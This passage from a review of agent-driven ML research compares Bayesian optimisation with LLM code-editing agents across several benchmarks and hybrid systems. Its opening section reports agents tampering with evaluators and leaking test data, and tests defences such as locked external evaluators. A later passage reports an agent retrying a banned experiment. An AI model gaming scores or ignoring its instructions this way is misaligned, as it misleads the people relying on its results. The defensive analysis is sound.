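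This can happen even if the agent never changes the seed, because every new edit is another chance at a lucky result. A lucky run can improve the recorded score while replacing a good script with a worse one. Jain and colleagues prove that the best val_bpb in such a loop never gets worse, and conclude that running it indefinitely is safe, but their proof applies only to the recorded score.

### Locked evaluators

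The obvious defence against tampering is to keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach. The evaluator should load the saved model and calculate the score itself, because the agent can easily fake a number that its program prints. Atinafu and Cohen tested this defence, along with a ban on reading test data during training, using scripts written to attempt both kinds of cheating.

| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
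|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean external evaluator | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each defence stopped one attack but had no effect on the other. With ordinary agents, the external evaluator increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. That slowdown matters when the number of runs limits the search, but it is small compared with a night spent building on a false result.

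Neither defence would have helped in the entity and near-copy tasks of Prasad and colleagues, where the agents could exploit the flaw using only the training data and the public features. In the entity task, the hidden test revealed the problem because it contained new entities. The lookup would have worked if the entities had been the same as in the public test. A hidden test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, so the test's designer has to anticipate how future data will differ.

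### Development and test scores

Arbor uses one score to guide the search and another to decide what to keep. The agents testing individual changes see only the development score. If a change improves that score enough, a separate tool runs the held-out test on a fresh copy of the code, and the change enters the main version only if it also beats the current best on that test.

One of Arbor's tasks, improving a program that solves problems in a computer terminal, shows why this is useful. The task had 36 problems for development and 53 for testing. Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with two commercial coding agents.

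| Version | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 58.3% | 69.8% |
| Codex | 63.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Code | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| Arbor | 72.2% | 77.4% |

Claude Code had the best development score, with a gain equivalent to solving six more problems, but it gained the equivalent of only one on the test. This looks like overfitting to the development problems. The test ranking is less certain, since only three problems separate Arbor from Claude Code.

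Arbor's test score may also be too high, because the system consults the test during the search and keeps whichever version scores best on it. If chance typically moves a version's test score by three percentage points, the best of five equally good versions will score about 3.5 points too high on average. The paper's general description of Arbor has the test being used during the search, but its account of the terminal task says the test set was not used until the search was over. If the general description is right, some of Arbor's lead may come from this selection.

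Statistics can limit the damage. Suppose the test has $n$ independent problems and the search learns only whether each of $k$ versions passed. The answers can form at most $2^k$ different sequences, so, leaving aside the agent's own randomness, they can lead to at most $2^k$ final programs. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them at once, implies that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the final program's test score differs from its true success rate by at most

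$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 problems and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 1.9 percentage points if nobody consults the test set during the search, and 4.2 points after 20 yes-or-no answers. With 53 problems, it is 19 points before any answers and 26 after five. Typical errors are smaller than the bound, but a small test set gives weak guarantees even when new, and revealing exact scores instead of yes-or-no answers would weaken them further. It is safest to use three sets of data: one to guide the search, one to decide which changes to keep, and one to use only once, for the final result.

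The test also has to vary whatever the search might have overfitted. In Arbor's autoresearch task, the final test reran the chosen script with two new seeds, apparently on the same validation text. Arbor's val_bpb was 1.029 in development and 1.028 in the test, so its improvement did not depend on a lucky seed. Rerunning with new seeds does not show whether the improvement would hold on different text.

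## Experiments comparing hyperparameter search with code editing

A Bayesian optimiser and a code-editing agent differ both in which candidates they can reach and in how they choose among them. If the agent performs better, the reason may be that code edits can reach better candidates than hyperparameter changes can, or that a language model chooses better than a surrogate model. Some published experiments vary both factors, and others hold one constant.

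### Nine methods on train.py

In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues ran nine search methods on train.py, each for 24 hours of training time with three random seeds. The 24 hours excluded the time the language models took to reply. Every search started from the default script.

Random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES chose values for the 14 hyperparameters. Three methods built on a language model did the same. Two were the versions of LLAMBO, and the third was a "list-only" agent that read the history and named the next set of values. An eighth method edited the code, and the ninth, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

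The code-editing agent was much simpler than a commercial coding agent. In each round it received the best script so far and the record of earlier experiments, and returned a complete new script with a one-line description of the change. It had no tools, so it could not look up a paper or analyse the code with another program. The usual language model was Qwen3.5-27B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but the researchers repeated the code-editing search with several other models.

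| Method | What it can change | Best val_bpb (mean ± standard deviation) | Runs out of memory | Runs per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% | 317 |
| Code editing, Claude Opus 4.6 | whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% | 302 |
| SMAC | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% | 431 |
| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% | 336 |
| Code editing, Qwen3.5-27B | whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% | 324 |
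| Code editing, Gemini 3.1 Pro | whole script | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% | 308 |
| LLAMBO, original design | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% | 496 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% | 568 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% | 629 |
| List-only agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% | 289 |
| Code editing, Qwen3.5-0.8B | whole script | 0.9910 ± 0.0001 | 19% | 369 |

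The results of code editing depended heavily on the language model. The smallest Qwen model made almost no progress in about 370 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scripts failed in 87% to 94% of attempts. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent made real progress, but the conventional methods reached a similar score about four times as fast.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory failures matters more than trying varied candidates. The table supports this only in part. A run that exceeds the memory limit fails within half a minute, so crashes use up little of the 24 hours. Random search still completed about 250 runs per search, compared with about 280 for TPE. Its main weakness was that it didn't use the results of those runs to choose later candidates. The list-only agent almost never crashed but still did worse than random search.

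That agent failed because it hardly explored. With each hyperparameter's range scaled to length 1, its consecutive candidates were 0.06 apart on average, compared with 0.41 for TPE, and it stayed near its starting point all day. The same language model did better when it could edit the whole script. This might be because editing code allows better candidates, or only because the model makes larger changes when it writes code.

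### A gap of 0.0002

Ferreira and colleagues also conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the best conventional methods without closing it, even with Opus 4.6. The averages for TPE and Opus 4.6 differ by 0.0002. With three searches each, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2 + 0.0027^2}{3}} \approx 0.0019,$$

nearly ten times the difference itself. Detecting a true gap of 0.0002 with 80% probability would take about 2,100 searches per method, or almost six years on one processor for each. The two methods are effectively tied, and a gap that small would not matter in practice anyway.

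Other gaps in the table are clearer. TPE beat random search by more than six standard errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five. TPE's lead over Qwen3.5-27B is only 1.6 standard errors, because the Qwen searches varied so much. CMA-ES also varied a lot. Its best search reached 0.9741, which is better than every average in the table, and its worst reached 0.9829.

The tie is limited evidence about Bayesian optimisation in general, because TPE and SMAC were the only Bayesian methods tested and neither used a Gaussian process. Gaussian-process packages beat TPE in the 2020 challenge that Turner and colleagues organised, but train.py would be a harder test for them because its runs crash frequently.

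The conventional methods also had human help. Ferreira and colleagues set the ranges, and Karpathy had already chosen which quantities to define as named constants at the top of the file. The code-editing agent could see those constants in the script, but it received no ranges and had to decide how far to move each value.

However, the agents lacked tools, and newer models have since replaced all those tested. Ferreira and colleagues mention that Karpathy's own agent reached a val_bpb of about 0.978 in fewer than 100 runs, while TPE needed 317 runs to reach an only slightly lower score. Karpathy used a different processor, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but his result suggests that the March comparison did not show code-editing agents at their best.

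### Newer models on the same script

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, came closest to repeating the comparison with newer models. They started from autoresearch's script and ran six agent systems with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They also ran TPE over a predefined list of hyperparameters. Each search had 100 experiments of up to ten minutes each.

Each search minimised one of nine measures of resource use, such as the number of parameters or the training time, rather than val_bpb, which only had to stay below 1.05, a limit slightly worse than the original script's score. Limits on other resources prevented a search from reducing its use of one resource by using more of another. The table covers five of the nine targets, with Opus 5 as the agents' model. Sequential Search, the simplest agent system, keeps one program and tests one change at a time.

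| Target (lower is better) | Original script | TPE | Sequential Search | Best agent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, millions | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Seconds of training to reach 1.05 | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 |
| Tokens of training to reach 1.05, millions | 399 | 388 | 152 | 152 |
| Peak memory in training, GiB | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Memory per user request, KiB | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 | 1 |

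TPE came last on all nine targets. Its Elo rating, computed from head-to-head results, was 1039, while the agent systems' ratings ranged from 1350 to 1729.

Some of these targets favour code editing. Memory per request mostly consists of what the model stores about earlier text. TPE could halve it by choosing a smaller network, but reducing it to 1 KiB almost certainly requires a different way of handling earlier text, which no setting of the listed hyperparameters would produce. Chen and colleagues describe TPE as specialised for minimising validation loss, but the algorithm treats all scores alike, so any specialisation must come from the list of hyperparameters.

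The results for training time and training tokens are harder to dismiss, because they measure how quickly the model learns, which is close to what val_bpb measures after a fixed time. The agents cut both by more than half, while TPE barely changed either. TPE had only about a third as many runs as in the March experiment, and with one search per target it is hard to tell how much of the difference was luck. Even so, gaps this large and consistent suggest that strong models now find useful changes to train.py beyond adjusting its constants. Nobody has yet shown by how much these models would beat TPE on val_bpb itself.

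The loop around the language model also made a large difference. Sequential Search came second with both models, ahead of several much more elaborate systems. AutoScientists, a team of agents, came first with Opus 5 but fell well behind with GPT-6 Astra, where it used only about 30 of its 100 experiments. Any comparison of an agent with an optimiser is therefore a comparison of particular versions of each.

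### Architecture and tuning, separated

Wijaya kept the language model the same and varied only what it was allowed to change. The study made 3,106 five-minute runs on English, protein and molecule text, using a model of about 8.6 million weights. It compared four conditions:

- **Full agent.** OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, could edit anything in the script, and its instructions encouraged it to explore architectures.
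- **Tuning only.** The same agent could change learning rates, batch size, weight decay, the warm-up schedule and the optimiser's settings. Its instructions ruled out any change to the model's structure.
- **Random architectures.** A program drew the depth, width, number of attention heads, activation function and type of attention at random, and left the other settings at their defaults.
- **Default.** The original script ran once, unchanged.

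Each search had about 100 experiments, and each searching condition had three to five searches per kind of text. If $b$ is the average of the best val_bpb values in a condition, Wijaya defines the share of the improvement due to tuning as

$$\frac{b_{\text{default}} - b_{\text{tuning}}}{b_{\text{default}} - b_{\text{full}}},$$

and assigns the rest to architecture.

| Text | Improvement by the full agent (bits per byte) | Share from tuning | Share from architecture |
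|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0299 | 19% | 81% |
| Molecules | 0.0102 | 151% | −51% |
| Proteins | 0.0098 | 6% | 94% |

On English text, val_bpb fell from 1.153 to 1.147 with tuning alone and to 1.123 with the full agent. The improvement from architecture changes was statistically significant (p = 0.009). On proteins, neither tuning nor architecture changes produced a significant improvement, because the scores in all four conditions were within 0.3% of each other.

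The molecule shares look strange because tuning alone did better than the full agent, scoring 0.581 against 0.586 (lower is better). That gap may be chance (p = 0.246). Wijaya calls architecture search counterproductive for molecules and quotes p = 0.001 in the abstract, but that p-value compares tuning with the default script. The evidence that the tuning-only agent improved sooner is stronger, because its progress curve was significantly lower on average over the 100 experiments (p = 0.015). The default architecture may have already suited short strings built from 37 symbols, so that experiments on new architectures were mostly wasted.

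Bayesian optimisation could reach part of the 81%. Wijaya counts depth, width, attention heads and attention windows as architecture, but Ferreira and colleagues' list of 14 hyperparameters includes DEPTH, ASPECT_RATIO (which sets the width), HEAD_DIM and WINDOW_PATTERN. The best English architectures typically used long-range attention in every layer, one of the six window patterns on that list. They also shared one set of attention keys and values among all heads, which a programmer could add to the search as one more numeric hyperparameter. Other changes that helped, such as gated layers and a learned scale for each layer's contribution, needed new code.

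The results for random architectures support this reading. On English text, the full agent's progress was not significantly better than that of random draws from a fixed list of architectures (p = 0.632). With so few searches, this is weak evidence that they were equal. A Bayesian optimiser that searched architectures and learning rates together might still have matched the agent, but Wijaya did not run one. Both agent conditions used a language model to choose, so the study measures the value of a wider search space and does not test whether a surrogate would have chosen better within either space.

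The division also does not show how much each of the agent's own edits contributed. A new architecture may have helped only with a new learning rate, but the calculation assigns the whole gain to architecture.

### Agents and optimisers with the same list

By contrast, *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) kept the search space the same for every method. Its 30 machine-learning tasks came from published research code and covered areas such as language, vision and time series. Twelve language-model agents and three conventional methods could change only the hyperparameters that each project's code or documentation exposed.

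Every method saw the result of the same baseline run and then had five more runs, each with about a tenth of the original training budget. The score for a task was

$$\frac{\text{final result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{published result} - \text{baseline}},$$

cut off at −1 and 1. A score of 0 thus equals the baseline and 1 equals the published result.

| Method | Average score | Tasks where the final run beat the baseline |
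|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60.0% |
| Variant of BOHB | 0.018 | 45.6% |
| Gemma2-2B (lowest-scoring agent) | −0.001 | 55.6% |
| Random search | −0.034 | 48.9% |
| TPE | −0.113 | 40.0% |

All 12 agents had a higher average score than random search and TPE, and ten beat the BOHB variant. This seems to contradict the March results on train.py, where TPE easily beat the list-only agent. That agent ran only on small language models, but the number of runs probably matters more. Under the original BOHB's $d + 3$ rule, even a task with only two hyperparameters would use all five runs on random candidates, so a surrogate had almost no chance to help here.

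The scoring rule also worked against the conventional methods. Only the fifth run counted, even if an earlier one had been better. An optimiser may use its last run to explore, because it ordinarily returns the incumbent, the best result found so far. If the methods had done that here, none could have scored below zero. Random search's last run is one random draw, and it beat the baseline 48.9% of the time. If that chance were the same for every task, the best of five draws would beat the baseline about 97% of the time. The true figure is surely lower because some tasks are harder than others, and the agents would also gain from being scored on their best run. We therefore cannot tell from the published scores which approach would lead under the usual rule.

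The agents also received more information, including a description of the task and the training logs. When Huai and colleagues withheld the results of Qwen3-32B's own runs, its average score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, which was still higher than any conventional method's. The model could therefore choose settings that improved on the baseline without feedback from its own experiments.

Such knowledge is valuable when only a few runs are possible, but it may not have to come from a language model. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compared a language-model adviser with conventional search on tabular data, using equal budgets and repeated searches. The adviser's apparent early advantage came from the default configuration the researchers had given it. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation and made no measurable difference on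 new data. When conventional search started from the same default, it matched the adviser within a few evaluations and then outperformed it.

The most useful missing experiment would compare agents using current models with TPE and a Gaussian process on the same list of hyperparameters, at several budgets such as 5, 50 and 300 runs. Each method would start from the same configuration and return the best one it had tested. Existing results suggest that agents would lead early, but it is unknown whether TPE or a Gaussian process would still overtake the strongest models later.

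### What agents change when they can change anything

An agent that is allowed to edit code may still change only hyperparameters. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. The researchers then trained each edited program from scratch for up to 12 hours and measured the result with a test the agents had never seen. On their scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

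A language model classified the changes in 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agent changed only how the run was carried out, for example the training length, learning rate, choice of saved checkpoint or number of trainable weights. These submissions averaged 0.126. The other 122 also changed how the model learned, by altering the loss, update rule, data or source of supervision, and averaged 0.226.

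More than half of the submissions thus made the kinds of changes that AutoML systems have long handled. Chi and colleagues think the agents' edits to train.py also behave like hyperparameter search. If so, the tie between TPE and Opus 4.6 is less surprising, because both were mostly searching among the same candidates.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger systems were more likely to change how the model learned, so the higher average does not prove that those changes caused the gain. Individual cases are more convincing. In a task to train an agent to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning, the submissions with perfect scores first generated puzzles, labelled each step with its best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. In a task to remove weights from a trained model, one submission added two more rounds of training, and the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction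 error) fell from 53.4 to about 13. An optimiser restricted to the original settings could not have made either change.

One submission did the opposite, turning a programming task into a numerical one. The task was to combine 72 trained models into one, and the original code averaged their weights. The agent built a test that scored a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of 190, which made it practical to optimise the 72 coefficients directly, a kind of problem that conventional optimisers are good at.

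Raising the agents' reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learned from 8% to 64%. Ferreira and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 with reasoning switched off, which may have held back its code editing in the same way.

### Human experts as the yardstick

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people on eight open-ended research tasks, including choosing data for pre-training and fine-tuning existing models. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried out every experiment, to separate the choice of experiments from programming skill. The model or person being tested only described what to try and interpreted the results, with a limit of 40 hours on one processor.

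They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only seven tasks (Opus 5.5 refused the eighth) and the multiplier often differed by orders of magnitude between them. This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best expert on such tasks, but weak evidence of how much more efficiently. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the results with Opus 4.6 on train.py may already understate what agents can do.

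The comparison included human experts and a deliberately weak solution to each task, but no conventional optimiser such as TPE, so it cannot show how much of the advantage came from better ideas and how much from more efficient tuning. If a model found a good recipe after ten hours and spent the other 30 adjusting its settings, TPE might have done the adjusting as well or better. Running TPE on the best expert's recipe would show how much tuning alone could add, and running it on the model's recipe would show how well the model had tuned it.

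Jaffe and Sherburn provide indirect evidence that the solutions involved more than tuning. A language model classified 540 final solutions by novelty. Most solutions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 only tuned a known recipe, while most from runs above that level combined several known components in a way that no single publication had. None of the 540 contained a component new to the literature. Programming such combinations into a Bayesian optimiser's search space would have been much of the work the tasks required.

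Some real research tasks have no clear score, and a Bayesian optimiser needs one to start. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data from two models. The models usually built their own tests and continued, but their multipliers fell by about half. With only four tasks, the fall was not statistically significant.

The study also found that the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. A surrogate would help with this weakness, because a Gaussian process that estimates measurement noise allows for it automatically.

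Jaffe and Sherburn also tested language models as surrogates. The models read the description of a planned experiment and the scores of earlier ones, then predicted the new score. Using the previous score as the prediction gives an error of 0.61, and unavoidable noise gives an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half the gap between the two. The only baselines were repeating the previous score and repeating the best one. A comparison with a statistical model fitted to the same scores would have been informative.

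### How gains build up over weeks

Short benchmarks cannot show how a search behaves over months. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent for ten weeks as it redesigned an unusual image classifier. The agent ran about 100 experiments in sequence, making a single change in each and keeping it only if accuracy improved.

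On the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose by 26.9 percentage points, from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first change, which added a feedforward layer to each block, accounted for 21.4 of those points (79.5%). This layer is a standard component that the starting network lacked, so the improvement is due at least as much to the weak starting point as to the agent. We should not expect a similar gain from a search that starts from a carefully tuned script.

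| Stage on CIFAR-10 | Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per change kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic architecture | 6 | 67% | 5.71 points |
| Training settings and layout | 7 | 71% | 0.32 points |
| Plateau | 29 | 21% | 0.17 points |
| After access to papers and encouragement to edit code | 25 | 38% | 0.19 points |

Over 29 experiments, the agent kept adjusting the configuration and gained only about one point. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to published papers and told it that it could change the code. The share of experiments that altered code rose from 5% to 76%, and the next 25 experiments added 1.5 points. The researchers regard the wider choice of actions as the main reason the plateau ended. That is plausible, but several instructions changed at once, and there was only one run of one agent.

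The agent had no signal that the configuration settings were exhausted. A Bayesian optimiser would have had an imperfect one, because when the expected improvement is close to zero everywhere in the search space, more runs over the same list are unlikely to improve the result. But the optimiser could not have extended the list, so someone would still have had to do that. Later in the project, the agent wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operator, and then proposed another small variation on the current one.

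Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), engineers at Amazon, ran a longer campaign on a working product in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*. They used Karpathy's loop for twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments on two parts of a book recommendation system, which they call System A and System B. In System A, the agent rewrote the whole training script, and each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. In System B, it changed only hyperparameters and the network's configuration, and each experiment took 6 to 52 minutes.

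With System A, six suggestions included the customer's next purchase 1.82 times as often as with a version that engineers had spent four weeks tuning by hand. System B improved the similarity of books grouped together by a factor of 2.1 over a version with two to three days of manual work. The two factors cannot be compared because the tasks, measures and starting points were different.

科技行者's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026), a Chinese news article about the deployment, gives a more direct comparison. System A's hand-tuned rate was 3.79%. An agent that could change only the configuration reached 3.73%, slightly worse than the engineers, and the code-editing version reached 6.90%. The code-editing version also had two helper agents, one to repair scripts before they ran and one to suggest a new direction when progress stopped, so the freedom to edit code may not explain the whole difference.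 A language model made the choices in the configuration-only version as well, so the comparison does not include conventional optimisation.

System A improved unevenly. After five experiments without progress, the article reports, the second helper suggested changing how the program represented customers' purchases. The rate rose from 5.48% to 5.98% within three experiments, the largest jump from any single suggestion. In System B, five consecutive experiments at one point tested changes that moved the score by no more than 0.008. About 18% of System A's experiments produced nothing usable because of problems such as memory limits and faulty communication between processors.

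Chandran and colleagues also found that the agents repeated experiments that had already failed. System B's agent was told that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and should not be tried again, but it tried this at least six times, reasoning that the circumstances had changed. A Gaussian process would have used the first poor result in every later prediction, which is an advantage as long as the rest of the program stays the same. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the circumstances did change. Removing drop-path, a form of regularisation, raised accuracy by 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 0.60 points when the agent moved to a larger network and harder images.

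## Methods that combine statistical models with code-writing agents

Several research groups have combined a language model with a statistical method, because agents can write changes that nobody listed in advance and surrogates make systematic use of earlier results. The combinations differ mainly in which part chooses the next run and which part predicts its score.

### A language model that advises an optimiser

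In Centaur, the hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues tested on train.py, CMA-ES runs the search and a language model sometimes intervenes. The state of CMA-ES has three parts: the mean $\mu$ is the current centre of the search, the step size $\sigma$ sets how widely candidates spread, and the covariance matrix $C$ records which hyperparameters should change together. Each round goes like this:

1. CMA-ES draws a candidate.
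2. With a probability of 30%, the program shows this candidate to a language model, together with $\mu$, $\sigma$, $C$, the five best configurations and the last 20 runs. The language model may replace the candidate with its own.
3. The program runs the chosen candidate, and CMA-ES updates its distribution from the result, whichever part made the choice.

Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES because its state fits easily into a prompt. The mean is a configuration and the step size is a single number, whereas the predictions of a Gaussian process over 14 hyperparameters are hard to summarise in words.

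The language model almost always replaced the candidate. Qwen3.5-27B did so every time and the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B 95% of the time. In run 136 of one search, the two parts disagreed on these values:

| Hyperparameter | CMA-ES | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| WINDOW_PATTERN | LLLL | SSSS |
| DEVICE_BATCH_SIZE | 61 | 64 |
| TOTAL_BATCH_SIZE | 133,143 | 131,072 |
| SCALAR_LR | 0.208 | 0.3 |

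The language model's version reached a val_bpb of 0.9837 and became the new incumbent. Short attention windows save memory and batch sizes that are powers of two suit the hardware, but neither fact is built into CMA-ES. The example does not show which change helped, because four values changed at once and the loop never ran CMA-ES's own candidate.

In the same search, 6 of the language model's 88 runs set a new record (7%), compared with 18 of CMA-ES's 187 (10%). The language model's proposals were no more likely to set a record than CMA-ES's, so any benefit from them may have come from moving CMA-ES's distribution to a better region.

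| Method | Best val_bpb (mean ± standard deviation, three searches) |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES alone | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 ± 0.0013 |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

With the 27B model, Centaur's lead over TPE is less than half a standard error. With Opus 4.6 it is 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive given three searches per method. With either language model, Centaur's results also varied less between searches than those of CMA-ES alone.

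The search did much worse when the language model controlled most of the runs. With the 27B model, the average result (lower is better) was 0.9746 when the model controlled half of the runs and 0.9902 when it controlled 80%. The second figure is barely better than the unmodified script's and almost equal to that of the list-only agent, which hardly explored. Each of these averages comes from only two searches.

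The 0.8B model reached 0.9744 when it controlled only 10% of the runs, close to the result with Opus 4.6. A model that small probably contains little information about training transformers, so CMA-ES may benefit from any occasional jump to a different configuration. A control experiment that replaced the language model's changes with random ones would test this.

Centaur searches a fixed set of 14 hyperparameters. Ferreira and colleagues suggest pairing CMA-ES with a code-editing agent so that this set could change during the search.

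### An agent that calls a surrogate

Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, put the language model in charge. Their agent, Sara, operates a Bayesian optimisation program called lenz by typing commands. Before each evaluation, Sara can use lenz in three ways:

- **Probe.** It can ask for predicted scores, or for diagnostics such as how well the Gaussian process predicts runs left out of its fit.
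- **Propose.** It can ask for the candidate with the highest acquisition value, either in the whole search space, within narrower bounds or near the incumbent.
- **Reconfigure.** It can change the ranges, the acquisition function, the objectives or the constraints.

These commands don't use any of the evaluation budget. Sara then runs the proposed candidate, a modified version of it or something else. The system would be ordinary Bayesian optimisation if Sara always accepted one proposal from an unchanged configuration, and a language model choosing alone if Sara never used lenz.

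Brunzema and colleagues compared Sara with the standard Bayesian optimisation package Ax, Centaur, and a version of LLAMBO that asks a language model directly for the next candidate. The table gives the median final regret over ten searches, where regret is the gap between the best score found and the best possible score. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the language model was Claude Opus 4.8.

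| Problem | Description given to the language model | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara | Sara with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann function, 6 variables | no | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Ackley function, 20 variables | no | 6.5 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Heck reaction, simulated | yes | 2.3 | 24.6 | 39.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, simulated | yes | 7.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
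| Neural network tuning, Covertype data | yes | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Neural network tuning, Dionis data | yes | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Without a description, Sara with Opus 4.8 did about as well as Ax. On the simulated reactions, the description let Sara start in a productive region, and the Gaussian process then refined the settings. LLAMBO also started well but stopped improving far from the optimum. The researchers had modelled these reactions on real ones, so a language model's chemical knowledge was relevant by design.

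To measure what the surrogate contributed, the researchers hid lenz's predictions and proposals from the agent. The full system did clearly better than the agent without the surrogate on random functions of 12 and 16 variables, but those functions were drawn from a Gaussian process, so they met the surrogate's assumptions exactly. On the Hartmann and Ackley functions, the agent without the surrogate sometimes recognised the function from its scores, even though the researchers had renamed the variables and moved the optimum. Results on well-known test functions can therefore overstate how well language models optimise.

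Sara can also change the problem during a search. In one demonstration, Sara was minimising a model's loss under a compute limit when it received an instruction to map the whole trade-off between loss and compute. It made compute a second objective and continued the search using all the earlier results. It could reuse them because lenz stores the raw measurements and refits its model whenever Sara queries it.

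Agents have also supervised Bayesian optimisation in real laboratories. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program to run the repetitive loop, and the agent steps in only when something needs interpretation. In a five-day chemistry campaign of 23 experiments, the system raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59%, at a lower cost than a campaign directed by people. In another campaign, it found and corrected a measurement failure partway through, whereas a standard optimiser would have treated the faulty measurements as valid data. The system then narrowly missed its target and concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach it.

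Sara and lenz need a search space of numbers and named options, and Brunzema and colleagues state that code edits are outside their scope. The same loop could handle code edits if lenz had a useful kernel over programs, but current code embeddings do not reliably provide one.

### Language models that write the optimiser

A language model can also write the optimisation algorithm itself. Li, van Stein and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMEA-BO*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a working template of Bayesian optimisation and had it write new versions. The model chose the surrogate, acquisition function and initial design for each version. An evolutionary search kept the best algorithms and prompted the model to modify or combine them. Each search tested 100 algorithms on ten mathematical functions of five variables, with 100 evaluations per function. Early attempts without the template failed completely.

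The best algorithms found by searching over code beat established optimisers on 19 of 24 standard test functions. Ten of the 24 had also guided the search, which somewhat inflates the count, but the algorithms also did well on problems with more variables and on machine-learning tuning tasks. The search is practical here because test functions take almost no time to evaluate. It produces an ordinary optimiser that can then tune expensive training runs without a language model.

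*LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (2026) describes LLaMEA-HPO, a related system in which a language model writes each new algorithm and SMAC then tunes its hyperparameters. This keeps the system from rejecting a good code change just because it inherited the wrong hyperparameters. Tuning every edit to train.py this way would be slow. If each edit needed 17 tuning runs, one processor could test about 17 edits a day instead of 288.

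### LLAMBO and predictions in words

The methods so far use a statistical model or a search distribution to keep track of results. LLAMBO, a 2024 method first built on GPT-3.5, uses a language model instead. According to the summary in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026), the language model suggests the first configurations from a description of the problem, proposes later candidates and predicts their scores. The prompt contains past configurations and results as text. An acquisition function then ranks the candidates by the predictions.

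The language model's weights stay the same and only the prompt grows, so the method depends on how well the model can infer a pattern from a list of examples.

Seemingly small implementation choices matter. Optuna's version of LLAMBO gives its surrogate only whether each past run was in the best 20%, leaves out failed runs, and picks named options such as the window pattern at random. The original design gives the surrogate the actual scores and includes the failures. Both versions often ran out of memory on train.py, but only the original design's failures are good evidence that the language model made poor use of recorded crashes, because the surrogate in Optuna's version never received them.

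### Forecasts from competing explanations

BRAPO, a system for searching over programs, asks language models for predictions that later results can check. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRAPO*, designed it for searches that can afford only a few full tests, which they call formal evaluations. A round has six steps:

1. Several language-model agents each state a hypothesis about what limits the best program so far, without seeing the others' answers. Each also suggests ideas to try.
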